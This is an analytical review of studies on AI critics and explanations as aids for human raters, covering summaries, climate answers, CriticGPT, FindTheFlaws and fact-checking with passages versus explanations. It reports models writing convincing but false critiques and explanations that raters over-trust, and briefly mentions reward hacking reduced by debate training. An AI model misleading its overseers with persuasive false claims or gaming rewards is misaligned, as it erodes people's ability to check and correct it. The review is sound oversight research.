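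A second test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries. The model's estimates picked out the honest summary more reliably than its critiques did, even when it wrote many critiques and kept the one it scored as most helpful.

The model may have guessed that a summary was flawed without identifying a specific flaw that it could have reported. Saunders and colleagues suggest that it might recognize the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be weak. The results on artificial tasks were mixed. The estimates beat the critiques on a type of logic puzzle, but the critiques did better on addition and on multiple-choice reading questions.

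Whatever the cause, more capable models did not close the gap in this study. A developer could show raters the estimate alongside the critiques, but raters could only follow or ignore it, because it comes with no reasons they could check.

### Critiques of climate answers

Google's *Assessing Large Language Models on Climate Information* (Bulian, Schäfer and colleagues, 2024) applied the approach to a harder subject. The study collected answers of a few sentences each to 300 questions about climate change. A third of the questions were popular web searches, a third came from a list of climate myths, and GPT-4 wrote the rest from Wikipedia articles. All 32 raters had degrees involving climate or environmental studies and had passed an admission test. Three of them rated each answer. They could look something up quickly but were not supposed to do extensive research.

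They rated eight dimensions from 1 to 5. Four concerned presentation: style, clarity, correct language and tone. The other four concerned content:

- accuracy
- specificity, meaning that the answer is relevant and not vague
- completeness
- uncertainty, meaning that the answer conveys how sure scientists are

A rating of 1 or 2 required the rater to choose a specific issue from a list, such as "self-contradictory" or "not enough detail".

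GPT-4 wrote a separate critique for each dimension. It received a statement that the answer was good in that respect, with instructions to "express your disagreement with the statement in a concise sentence", or to write "No Critique" if it fully agreed. The aid was therefore designed to produce objections. For the four content dimensions, GPT-4 also received paragraphs from Wikipedia and had to quote from them word for word. Of these paragraphs, raters saw only what the critique quoted.

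The evidence was also slanted, but in the opposite direction, because the researchers asked GPT-4 for a Wikipedia article that supported the answer and then had it choose the most relevant paragraphs. If an answer repeated a mistake, this method was not especially likely to find the page that corrects it.

To test how critiques affected ratings, Bulian and colleagues compared three groups of raters judging GPT-4's answers: those who had never seen critiques, those who had seen them in earlier studies but now worked without them, and those who had critiques to help them. The second group had not seen these answers before.

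| Average rating (1–5) | Never exposed | Exposed earlier, now unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4.49 | 3.86 | 3.67 |
| Specificity | 4.41 | 3.43 | 3.13 |
| Completeness | 4.32 | 3.30 | 2.61 |
| Uncertainty | 3.38 | 2.78 | 2.21 |
| Tone | 4.35 | 3.24 | 3.26 |

The seven models in the study ranged from 2.81 to 3.81 on accuracy, so showing critiques lowered GPT-4's score by almost as much as the difference between the best and worst models. On completeness, critiques lowered its score by 1.71 points, while the models differed by less than half a point. Accuracy ratings from aided and unaided raters are therefore hardly comparable.

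### Did the critiques reveal real problems?

Bulian and colleagues give examples in which raters noticed a problem only with the aid, but some are less clear than the ratings suggest. One answer explained why single-family houses cause more toxic emissions than apartment buildings. According to the critique, the explanation was plausible but lacked evidence. The average accuracy rating was 4 without the critique and 1.6 with it, and raters marked the answer as "incorrect" and "anecdotal", among other things. The critique included no claim that anything in the answer was false. Raters seem to have treated the missing evidence as an error rather than a reason for doubt.

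In another example, the answer defended the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate science, against the charge that its consensus is fake. According to the critique, this strong defense might seem biased. The tone rating dropped from 4.6 to 2.3, though readers could reasonably disagree about whether the answer had a problem.

Raters did not always accept the critiques. GPT-4 criticized two answers about cows and climate change for not mentioning ways to reduce emissions, which the question had not asked about. Raters gave the more detailed answer 4.6 for completeness and the shorter one 2. Raters also gave higher scores when they found the critique unhelpful, which Bulian and colleagues take as a sign that raters were thinking critically. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who already thinks an answer is poor will naturally find a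 critique of it helpful.

Critiques also lowered the ratings when GPT-4 was the rater. It gave its own answers an average accuracy score of 4.95 without critiques and 4.13 with them. The quotations may have given it new information, or the score may have dropped because a list of objections lowers any rater's scores.

For a test with known errors, the researchers wrote 30 answers that each contained a particular issue. Three raters judged each answer with critiques and three without.

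| Issues found, of 30 | Unaided | Aided |
|---|---|---|
| By at least one rater | 25 | 28 |
| By a majority | 18 | 23 |
| By all three | 10 | 13 |

The majority found 60% of the issues without critiques and 77% with them. Adding up the rows shows that individual raters' detection rate rose from 59% (53 of 90 judgments) to 71% (64 of 90). This is encouraging, but the test was small. A gain of 5 issues in 30 has a p-value of about 0.06, even if the critiques never caused a majority to miss an issue it would otherwise have found.

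The scoring was strict. Every rater gave a low accuracy score to one answer that relied on anecdotal evidence, but this counted as a miss because they chose "incorrect" as the reason. The 77% also covers every issue on the list, including problems of presentation, so it isn't a detection rate for factual errors.

The larger problem is that all 30 answers in the validation had something wrong with them, so there were no clean answers on which to count false alarms. A rater who objected to everything would very likely have done well. The admission test for raters had deducted points for reporting issues that weren't there, but the validation had no such penalty. Bulian and colleagues warn that a model may convince raters of false issues, but they did not measure how often this happened. They report moderate agreement between raters on most dimensions, but do not compare agreement with and without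 the aid.

### After the aid is removed

Raters who had seen critiques in earlier studies kept giving lower ratings when the critiques were removed. About three-quarters of the difference between never-exposed and aided raters remained for accuracy, and all of it remained for tone. Bulian and colleagues conclude that raters learn from repeated exposure and perform better even without the aid.

That is plausible, since a critique of each dimension shows raters what kinds of fault to look for. Raters with earlier exposure also rated style and clarity slightly higher than the never-exposed group did, so they hadn't become harsher about everything.

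But finding more issues is only an improvement if the issues are real, and the answers in this comparison had no gold labels. Raters may instead have learned a stricter standard from GPT-4, for example that a short answer without statistics is incomplete. The result for tone fits this explanation well, because what counts as biased is largely a matter of where to draw the line. The never-exposed raters were also a separate pool of people, who may have differed in other ways. And the exposed raters had more experience with the task, which could have changed their ratings even if they had never seen a critique. (Google DeepMind later looked at practice over several rounds when it compared nine forms of assistance.)

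Trattner (2026) proposes in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that a convincing test would have people practice with the aid and, some time later, judge new claims without it. One comparison group would practice the same task without AI, and another would do something unrelated. The climate study used new material but had no group that practiced equally without critiques. It would also have needed known errors and known correct answers in the final round to distinguish better judgment from greater suspicion.

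Studies that measured later performance more directly are less encouraging. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025), 67 people judged over four weeks whether news headlines with pictures were real or fake. Talking to a chatbot based on GPT-4o improved their accuracy by 21% on average. Right after these conversations, they judged new items alone, and their accuracy on these was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start. Their accuracy before each session's conversations did not change significantly. As Trattner points out, no group went through the four weeks without AI, so the decline may have had another cause.

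*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and Dumbalska, 2026) reports randomized trials with control groups, involving 1,222 people and tasks such as mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People who had used AI did worse than the control groups once they no longer had it, and were more likely to give up. These tasks differ from rating with critiques because an assistant that supplies the answer leaves people little to practice, while a critique still requires the rater to decide whether an objection holds. The difference may be small, though, if aided raters mostly click "use" and move on.

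People are also poor judges of whether they have learned anything. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), participants played a game scored by how many of 64 discs they held at the end. Those with AI help averaged 27.3 discs, against 21.5 for those without. In later rounds without help, they had no reliable advantage over the control group but rated their own success higher than the control group rated theirs. Finding out whether critiques have made raters better at the job therefore requires testing them, not just asking them.

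## CriticGPT: more errors found and more false alarms

In 2024, OpenAI presented CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of ChatGPT's answers. Saunders and colleagues had trained their earlier critic to imitate people's critiques, but CriticGPT learned from people's ratings of critiques. It could therefore become better than those people at finding errors, and possibly also better at making incorrect critiques sound convincing.

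*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the paper by McAleese and colleagues that describes CriticGPT, is mostly about computer code, and looking for bugs isn't the same as checking facts. But it measures a critic's false claims more fully than the studies of summaries and climate answers did, and it includes a test on ordinary ChatGPT answers, most of which didn't involve code.

### Training on planted bugs

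The raters came from the pool of contractors that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, and reported a median of five years' experience with the programming language Python. Training went as follows:

1. A rater edited ChatGPT's code to plant a subtle bug. In one example, the original code made several separate empty lists. The altered code made several references to the same list, so that a change to one would change them all.
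2. The rater described the bug as if they had found it while reviewing the code.
3. The rater checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The researchers didn't enforce this strictly, but it made the bugs noticeably harder to find.
4. The same rater compared four critiques of the altered code, three from models and one based on the rater's own description. They scored each from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it named the planted bug, missed any severe problem, contained a nitpick, or contained an invented bug. They also gave an overall score.
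5. A reward model learned to predict the overall scores, and reinforcement learning adjusted the critic to write critiques with higher predicted scores.

Planting bugs makes the ratings more reliable because a rater who knows where the bug is can easily tell whether a critique found it. Without a known bug, raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

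But knowing about the planted bug doesn't help a rater judge the critique's other claims. If a critique identifies that bug and adds a plausible but false complaint, the rater may not notice that the complaint is false, and then the critic isn't penalized for it.

Planted bugs also differ from the ones models produce by themselves, so McAleese and colleagues used a second test set of natural bugs that an earlier rater had caught in ChatGPT's code. These were less severe and easier to find, as expected for bugs that had already been caught. Neither set covers natural bugs that everyone misses.

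### Choosing how many complaints to show

Critiques that made more claims were more likely to include the real bug, but also more likely to include something false or trivial. Models that more often invented bugs also caught more real ones.

OpenAI controlled this trade-off with a search procedure called Force Sampling Beam Search. Each comment in a critique begins with a highlight, a passage quoted from the answer, followed by the complaint about it. The procedure forces the critic to start a highlight and samples four ways of continuing. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, and extends each of those in four new ways. After four rounds there are 28 candidate critiques, and the procedure picks the one with the highest value of

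reward score + length modifier × number of highlights

Suppose a critique with two highlights has a reward score of 1.0 and one with five highlights has a score of 0.4. With a length modifier of 0.1, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9, but with a modifier of 0.3, the long one does, at 1.9 to 1.6. A developer can therefore make the critic produce more or fewer highlights without retraining it. The researchers tried settings that produced averages of two, three, four and five highlights, and used four as the standard.

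The CriticGPT researchers don't know which setting is best for training. To find out, they would have to collect ratings and train a model separately at each setting, which they considered too expensive.

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a later OpenAI post about an automated code reviewer, treat the choice as a matter of costs. A comment is worth showing if this sum is positive:

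P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

In an invented example, a bug would take an hour to fix later, checking a critic's comment takes ten minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. The comment is then worth showing if it has at least a 29% chance of being right. If the bug would take only 15 minutes to fix, the comment needs at least an 80% chance. The same reasoning applies to factual errors, so a critic for medical answers should probably have a lower threshold for reporting suspected errors than a critic for film trivia.

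### People, critic and team

To compare the critic with people, McAleese and colleagues had raters write their own critiques. Raters could run the code and consult manuals, and took a median of about 50 minutes per answer. Others then scored critiques from people, models and teams without knowing which was which.

| Comparison on natural bugs | First critique preferred |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT against an unaided person | 62.8% |
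| Person with CriticGPT against an unaided person | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT against ordinary ChatGPT | 62.7% |

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to people's critiques more than 80% of the time. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught far more of these bugs than people did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to people writing fewer comments. They rank gaps in people's knowledge of particular programming libraries second and the difficulty of the bugs third. They also think better reviewers than the people in the study surely exist.

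CriticGPT has an advantage on planted bugs because it trained mostly on them and learned not to mention kinds of error that were less common among them. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without the search procedure could be less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT, although it made fewer false claims.

The comparison of people, critic and team gave this pattern on natural bugs:

| Who wrote the critique | Coverage of severe problems | Nitpicks and invented bugs |
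|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Much higher | Most, though fewer than ordinary ChatGPT |
| Person with CriticGPT | Similar to CriticGPT alone | In between |

People helped filter out false claims. At the same level of coverage, the teams made fewer false claims than the search procedure could achieve by adjusting length alone. But they made more than people working alone, so raters let through complaints they wouldn't have made themselves. OpenAI's public announcement, *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), acknowledges that raters sometimes give wrong labels after seeing invented bugs.

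One published critique contains both real and doubtful complaints. The code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that files in a folder with a similar name could pass the check. It also criticized the code for printing error messages and for opening files only for reading, but McAleese and colleagues note that it overstated how serious these problems were.

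All the code in these two test sets had a known bug, so the false claims in the table are extra complaints about code that deserved a low rating anyway. They don't give a false-alarm rate for bug-free code.

Raters also had to judge which claims were false, and they agreed less on questions such as whether a critique contained nitpicks than on whether it named a known bug. In a talk that shares its title with the 2025 post, Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, said that even very experienced engineers find it hard to judge comments on code that isn't theirs. Trębacz had several times dismissed a comment and then found, after an hour's work, that it was right. Raters in the 2024 study may therefore have labeled some real bugs "invented" and accepted some that weren't real.

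### Pre-filled critiques

In the team condition, raters began with a form that contained CriticGPT's comments. They could keep, delete or edit each comment and add their own. They often kept or deleted comments, but less often edited them or added new ones. The deletions show that raters weren't simply approving every comment.

As in the summary study, it is less clear whether raters added so little because few problems were left or because they had stopped looking. But the form here was pre-filled, so a rater who changed nothing would submit all of the critic's claims, whereas raters in the summary study had to press a button to copy a critique.

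An experiment with 2,784 people suggests that raters' judgments can depend on how much work each option takes. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants checked suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. When they had to supply a correction for each error they flagged, they made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonus pay for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were skeptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who viewed automation favorably.

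In CriticGPT's form, a rater can delete a comment with one click, but has to check the claim first to know that it's false. Adding a comment requires finding a new problem and describing it. If raters avoid work as they did in the emissions task, they will keep some of the critic's false claims and leave out errors that the critic missed.

### A second look at "flawless" answers

In the test most relevant to factual accuracy, McAleese and colleagues had CriticGPT critique many answers from ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called "flawless". When it reported a problem, another rater reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the rater said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers.

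The 6% covers "flawless" answers in general, but the 24% covers only those in which CriticGPT reported a problem. If CriticGPT tended to pick out the worse answers, raters would have marked down more than 6% of them even without seeing a critique. We therefore can't conclude from these figures that critiques made raters four times as good at finding errors.

This selection could explain anything from none of the gap to all of it. Suppose second raters without critiques would mark down 6% of all "flawless" answers, and all of those were among the answers CriticGPT picked out. The table shows how many of the picked-out answers these raters would then mark down.

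| Share of answers in which CriticGPT reports a problem | Marked down without critiques, at most |
|---|---|
| 25% | 24% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 6% |

If CriticGPT reported problems in a quarter of the answers, selection alone could produce the 24%, even if the critiques had no effect on the raters. McAleese and colleagues don't give the actual share. Selection this perfect is unlikely, and the code experiments give good reason to think critiques also help people notice real errors. But we can't tell from the two percentages how much the critiques helped.

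Some raters may also have deferred to the critique, marking an answer down because the complaint sounded right. The raters didn't do this automatically, since in 76% of cases they reported no problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. But they were asked to consider a specific complaint, while the raters in the other check had to form their own view of the answer. There were no gold labels, so nobody knows how many of the accepted complaints were correct.

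A better test would use only answers in which the critic reported a problem, and randomize whether the second rater sees the critique. Any difference in ratings between the two groups would then come from seeing the critique. To tell whether raters were detecting real errors or deferring to the critic, the researchers could include answers known to be correct, paired with false critiques, and count how often raters marked those answers down.

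Selection still helps a developer who can recheck only some answers and wants to choose the ones most likely to be wrong. When the researchers prioritized answers whose critiques got the highest reward model scores, reviewers were more likely to find a problem and saw fewer invented problems.

### Whether ratings and models improve

A fuller critique doesn't guarantee a more accurate verdict. McAleese and colleagues tested this with difficult programming problems, using automated tests to determine which solutions were correct. Raters saw one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to pick the correct one without running the code. Giving raters critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help them choose correctly.

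This result appears in an appendix but deserves more attention, because preference training relies on such comparisons and Saunders and colleagues found no clear benefit in them either. However, the programming test was demanding. The researchers had sampled many solutions per problem to find ones that were hard to tell apart, but they gave an early critic only one attempt at each critique and no search procedure. The critic usually missed the bugs, so its critiques could give the raters little help.

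McAleese and colleagues didn't test whether training on aided ratings produces better models than training on unaided ones. They assumed that ratings based on more detected bugs would produce better models, and say a direct test would have been too expensive. They also say the assumption might fail because a critic can introduce new, consistent biases into the ratings. For example, if raters all accept the same false complaint, the reward model will learn to penalize something harmless.

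The closest recent test, the 2026 paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, uses a model judge instead of human raters. One model solves problems, and a second argues before the judge about whether the solution is right. As the title indicates, this training reduces reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing the task well. Human raters may be harder or easier to mislead than the model judge.

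OpenAI said in 2024 that it was beginning to use critics like CriticGPT in its rating process. By December 2025, Trębacz and colleagues described CriticGPT as designed for simpler tasks and unsuitable for deployment. They now recommend separate critics for training and for people. A training critic can be over-sensitive, because catching as many mistakes as possible matters more there. A critic that people read has to avoid false alarms, or people will stop using it.

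### Newer critics

Trębacz and colleagues built a code reviewer as part of GPT-5-Codex that can read a project's whole codebase and run code, which CriticGPT couldn't do. Human evaluators found that when GPT-5 saw only the proposed change, it made many important comments but also raised many false alarms. With access to the codebase and the ability to run code, it caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. The trade-off between finding errors and raising false alarms can therefore be improved. For factual claims, the equivalent would be a critic that can search for sources.

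In daily use at OpenAI, programmers changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure how often the comments were right, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Trębacz also reports that people are starting to rely on the reviewer's approval as a sign that code is safe. That is a different risk from accepting invented bugs, and experiments that show raters a critique of every answer can't detect it.

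Newer critics still produce false alarms. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged answers to geometry problems without seeing the reasoning behind them, and 21.6% of the answers it rejected with high confidence were correct, though stronger models have appeared since. Many tests don't look for false alarms. For example, *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) measures how many planted errors AI reviewers find in scientific papers, but doesn't directly measure how many of their complaints are wrong. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), which covers a trial at a large AI conference, survey respondents mentioned factual errors in the AI reviews and worried that these could mislead the human reviewers.

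Critiques may also make people agree more without making them more accurate. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a paper based on one AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. This is weak evidence because it involves only one paper and four people, and nobody knows the right score.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

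A critic can correctly conclude that an answer is wrong and still point to the wrong flaw. To detect this, researchers need test items with known flaws. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets of such items, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, and a mix of surgery, law and the constructed language Lojban. Each contains correct and flawed solutions, mostly with expert notes on what is wrong. For the science questions, experts, most with PhDs, revised the flawed solutions so that the errors would be subtle enough to fool a non-specialist with internet access.

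On the medical questions, even a specialist working without help missed most of the errors. The questions were hard, and an early-2024 version of GPT-4 had answered most of them incorrectly. A single clinician flagged 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones, and identified the actual error in only 34% of the flawed answers. In the 2026 version of *FindTheFlaws*, the best model identified the error in 80%. A current critic could therefore help a clinician a lot on such questions, although the study didn't test clinicians with critiques.

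The programming dataset shows that a correct conclusion can come with bad reasoning. An early version of GPT-4 wrote arguments about whether 648 short programs worked. Experts found problems in 323 of the arguments that reached the right conclusion. When newer models tried to find the flaws in such arguments, the best succeeded 40% of the time. Human programmers succeeded 26% of the time, though their low score may partly reflect disagreement about what counts as the flaw. A rater who follows a critique with a correct conclusion but flawed reasoning will be counted as accurate, but may learn the wrong lesson about what to look for.

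Raters' beliefs about the model can also affect their judgments. Partway through the medical work, the researchers told the clinicians that GPT-4 had answered only 20% of these questions correctly. One clinician's agreement with GPT-4 then fell from 69% to 58%, and their agreement with the answer key rose from 46% to 58%. The other clinicians, as a group, showed no significant change.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues studied this kind of deference directly in *Confirmation bias* (2025). Participants knew that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-4, was usually but not always right. In one study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with it, and half first read its arguments for both possible answers. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage but improved accuracy where the model was wrong. In a second study, people checked the model's long answers online, some with research guidance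 from the model. With or without this guidance, they became more confident in its answers after searching, even when the answers were wrong.

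## Retrieved passages compared with model explanations

A rater can check a claim by reading source passages or a model's explanation of what those passages show. The explanation is much quicker to read, but a rater who relies on it will repeat the model's mistakes. The main experiment comparing the two dates from 2023 and used a model much weaker than current ones, so it matters whether studies with newer models found the same result.

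### Five groups and 200 tricky claims

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) recruited 80 people through Prolific, a website where researchers find paid participants. The researchers drew 200 claims, half true and half false, from FoolMeTwice, a dataset of claims that people wrote from Wikipedia articles to fool whoever checked them. Each claim took at least two sentences from Wikipedia to verify or refute. One of the true claims was that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons.

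Each participant judged 20 claims, half of them true, with no time limit. There were five groups of 16, and each group saw something different:

- the claim alone
- the claim and the ten most relevant paragraphs that a search system found in Wikipedia, averaging 188 words each
- the claim and a short explanation by GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time
- the claim and two GPT-3.5 texts side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false
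- the claim, the ten paragraphs and the explanation, with citations linking the explanation to the paragraphs

GPT-3.5 used the same ten paragraphs to decide whether each claim was true and explain why, so every explanation contained a verdict. The verdict was right for 78% of the claims, but would have been right for only 59.5% without the paragraphs.

People who saw only the claim were 59% accurate. Those with passages were 73% accurate and those with explanations 74%, and that one-point difference is well within what chance could produce. But people took an average of 2.53 minutes per claim with passages and 1.01 minutes with explanations. On these figures alone, a company that pays raters by the hour would choose explanations.

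### When the explanation was wrong

The averages look very different when the claims are split by whether GPT-3.5's explanation gave the right verdict. The claims are split the same way for every group, including the people who never saw that explanation.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the explanation was right | Accuracy where it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
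| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

On claims that the model explained wrongly, people who saw the explanation over-relied on it, and their accuracy fell below both chance and that of people with no help. People given retrieved passages also did much worse on these claims than on the others, but still slightly better than the unaided group.

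The figures in the right-hand column are rough because each participant saw only four or five claims with a wrong explanation. Judging by the spread that Si and colleagues report, the 19-point gap there between explanations and passages is a little over two standard errors, and the 14-point gap between explanations and no help is about 1.7. The evidence that explanations did worse than passages is therefore stronger than the evidence that they did worse than no help.

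When asked how they had decided, participants who accepted wrong explanations commonly wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even if the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. Others wrote that they knew nothing about the topic and so trusted ChatGPT. People spent about as long on claims with wrong explanations as on claims with right ones, so they don't seem to have become suspicious and slowed down.

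When people who saw only the explanation overruled a wrong one, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 called false a true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation said that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. One participant noticed that the explanation seemed to agree with the claim. Newer models presumably contradict themselves less often, which would give raters fewer clues that a verdict is wrong.

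People also sometimes rejected correct explanations, mostly because they relied on their own knowledge or guessed. One participant believed a false claim about a music room at Alcatraz because they thought they remembered it from a tour of the prison.

### How accurate an explanation has to be

Whether explanations beat passages depends on how often the explanations are right. Si and colleagues don't calculate where the balance tips, but their figures are enough to do it. If p is the share of claims for which the explanation is right, explanations give higher accuracy when

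0.87p + 0.35(1 − p) > 0.79p + 0.54(1 − p)

which simplifies to

0.08p > 0.19(1 − p)

and so to p > 0.19 / 0.27, or about 70%.

GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time, just above this threshold, which is why the two groups were almost equally accurate. If it had been right 60% of the time and people had behaved the same way, those with explanations would have been 66% accurate and those with passages 69%.

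The threshold is very uncertain because it depends on two differences between groups of 16 people. If both are off by one standard error, either both in favor of explanations or both against them, the threshold could be as low as 45% or as high as 90%.

Today's models would probably be right about far more than 78% of such claims. If a model were right about 95%, the same arithmetic would give 84% accuracy with explanations and 78% with passages. This advantage doesn't help much if the raters' job is to find the model's mistakes, because on the 5% of claims that the model got wrong, people with explanations would still be right only about a third of the time. Anyone who copied the model's verdicts would be 95% accurate, better than either group. In the actual experiment, copying every verdict would have scored 78%, compared with 74% for the people who read the explanations and judged for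 themselves.

This arithmetic also assumes that people would treat a better model's explanations the same way. They may learn to trust the model more, and its remaining mistakes may be harder to spot. Either would lower the 35% figure.

### Arguments for both sides

People are less likely to follow a wrong explanation if they also see the case for the opposite answer. Where the single explanation was wrong, accuracy was 56% in the group that saw both sides, compared with 35% in the group that saw only one, but where it was right, accuracy was 73% with both and 87% with one. On these figures, a single explanation gives higher accuracy than two opposing ones if it is right more than 60% of the time.

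Showing raters two opposing arguments also worked no better than showing them the passages. It did six points worse where the explanation was right, and its two-point advantage where the explanation was wrong could easily be due to chance.

GPT-3.5 could write a convincing case for a false claim. One such claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranks third in career wins. The text against it gave the correct rank, fifth, but the text in favor repeated that he ranks third. A reader who sees only these two texts can't tell which number came from Wikipedia and which the model made up.

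In 42% of the analyzed comments, people based their decision on which side was more convincing. In another 27%, they noticed that both texts supported the same answer, sometimes because GPT-3.5 had not followed the instruction to argue for the wrong side. The text against the Neptune claim, for example, presented proposals for future missions as proof of more than one visit, and 14 moons as a contradiction of "more than 13". People could use such failures as a hint about which side was right, but a model that argues well for either side wouldn't give them this hint.

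In a study by Recchia and colleagues, people who read two opposing arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those who only discussed the question with the model. The model alone was right 75% of the time.

### Passages and an explanation together

In the experiment by Si and colleagues, showing people the passages along with the explanation partly protected them against wrong explanations but saved no time. When the explanation was right, they were 87% accurate, the same as people who saw only the explanation. When it was wrong, they were 43% accurate, compared with 35% for people who saw only the explanation and 54% for those who saw only the passages. They took 2.7 minutes per claim.

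Si and colleagues conclude that combining passages with explanations offers no benefit over passages alone, which is a little too strong for groups of this size. Overall accuracy works out to about 77% for the combination and 73% for passages alone. Neither the gain where the explanation was right nor the loss where it was wrong was statistically significant, so the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

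The comments suggest that people given both passages and explanations did use the passages. When they overruled a wrong explanation, they relied on the passages 64% of the time and on a contradiction in the explanation only 16% of the time. When they rejected a correct explanation, it was usually because they had misread the passages or the passages didn't contain enough information. One person read about several Bee Gees tours, found nothing about the number eleven, and wrongly accepted the claim that the group had toured eleven times.

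### When the search misses the evidence

Incomplete retrieval can weaken both the passages and the explanations, because GPT-3.5 was given the same ten paragraphs that people saw. For 81.5% of the claims, these paragraphs contained every sentence needed to judge the claim. GPT-3.5's verdict was right for 80.4% of these claims and 67.6% of the others.

People also did worse on the claims with missing evidence, whichever aid they had, and the drop was especially large for the two groups that saw passages. The passage group scored only 54% on claims where the explanation was wrong, partly because nobody could have settled some of those claims from the paragraphs provided.

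Raters who check an explanation against the passages behind it can therefore notice when the model misread its sources, but not when the search missed the important source. To notice a missing source, they would have to search for themselves, and even searching didn't protect participants in the study by Recchia and colleagues from wrong answers.

### Checking data that a model extracted

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared passages and explanations on a more practical task. Researchers and lawyers increasingly use AI to fill in tables from large collections of documents, and someone then has to check the entries. The 162 participants, in three groups of 54, received a table with 15 entries about three news articles on threatened animals. The entries covered each study's location, the digital technology it used, the threat to the animal, the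 main finding and the researchers' recommendations.

GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, had filled in the table, and all 15 entries were correct. The researchers therefore had the model write a plausible wrong version of each entry, and they showed people a mix in which 30% of the entries were wrong. One group could open the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the entry's wording. The last group saw an explanation by GPT-OSS-20B, which was instructed to justify the entry whether or not it was correct.

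| | Full article | Three passages | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Entries accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong entries caught (calculated) | 74% | 81% | 40% |
| Correct entries rejected (calculated) | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and people were equally confident in all three groups. But people given explanations accepted far more entries and caught significantly fewer of the wrong ones.

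The last two rows are worked out from the rows above them. Accepted entries consist of correct entries that people accepted and wrong entries that they missed. Accurate judgments consist of correct entries that people accepted and wrong entries that they caught. Subtracting one from the other leaves only the wrong entries:

accuracy − share accepted = 0.3 × (2H − 1)

where H is the error detection rate. For the explanation group, this gives 0.808 − 0.865 = −0.057, so H is about 40%.

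These two rates give a sensitivity (d') of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for passages and 1.8 for explanations, so people told right entries from wrong ones about equally well in all three conditions. The criterion (c) is 0.35, 0.07 and 1.15 respectively, so explanations mainly made people much more reluctant to reject an entry. These are estimates from group averages, but the difference in the criterion is too large to come from rounding.

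The 2023 pattern therefore appeared again with a newer model. Raters given explanations were about as accurate as those given passages and judged faster, but they missed many more errors. Based on the calculated rates, explanations would give higher accuracy than passages if more than about 74% of the entries were correct. This threshold is close to the 70% from the earlier experiment, probably by coincidence, since the tasks and models differ.

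Some features of the design made explanations look worse than they might in practice. The researchers had the model defend wrong entries, while a developer would normally ask it to check them. Some explanations disputed the entries anyway, and the researchers kept them, which presumably helped people catch a few errors. The researchers also told participants that "a different AI will check the answer", but the same model had written both the entry and its defense. Many people would reasonably trust an independent check more than a model's defense of its own work.

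The researchers excluded people who repeatedly failed to open the aid. In ordinary work, some raters wouldn't look at it at all.

### Simple and complex entries

Irons and colleagues then separated simple entries, such as a location, from complex entries that combined information from several parts of the article, such as a list of threats. For simple entries, accuracy was about the same with all three aids. For complex entries, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than people with explanations. People with the full article were also somewhat more accurate than people with passages, but that difference could be due to chance.

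People with explanations accepted many more of the complex entries, possibly because these took more effort to check, while people with passages accepted fewer than people with the full article did. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to reject an entry when the three paragraphs weren't enough to confirm it, which would explain why passages had the highest false-alarm rate in the table. The analysis was exploratory, but it fits what Si and colleagues found about missing evidence. A few passages work well when the answer is in one place, but less well when a rater has to piece it together from a whole document.

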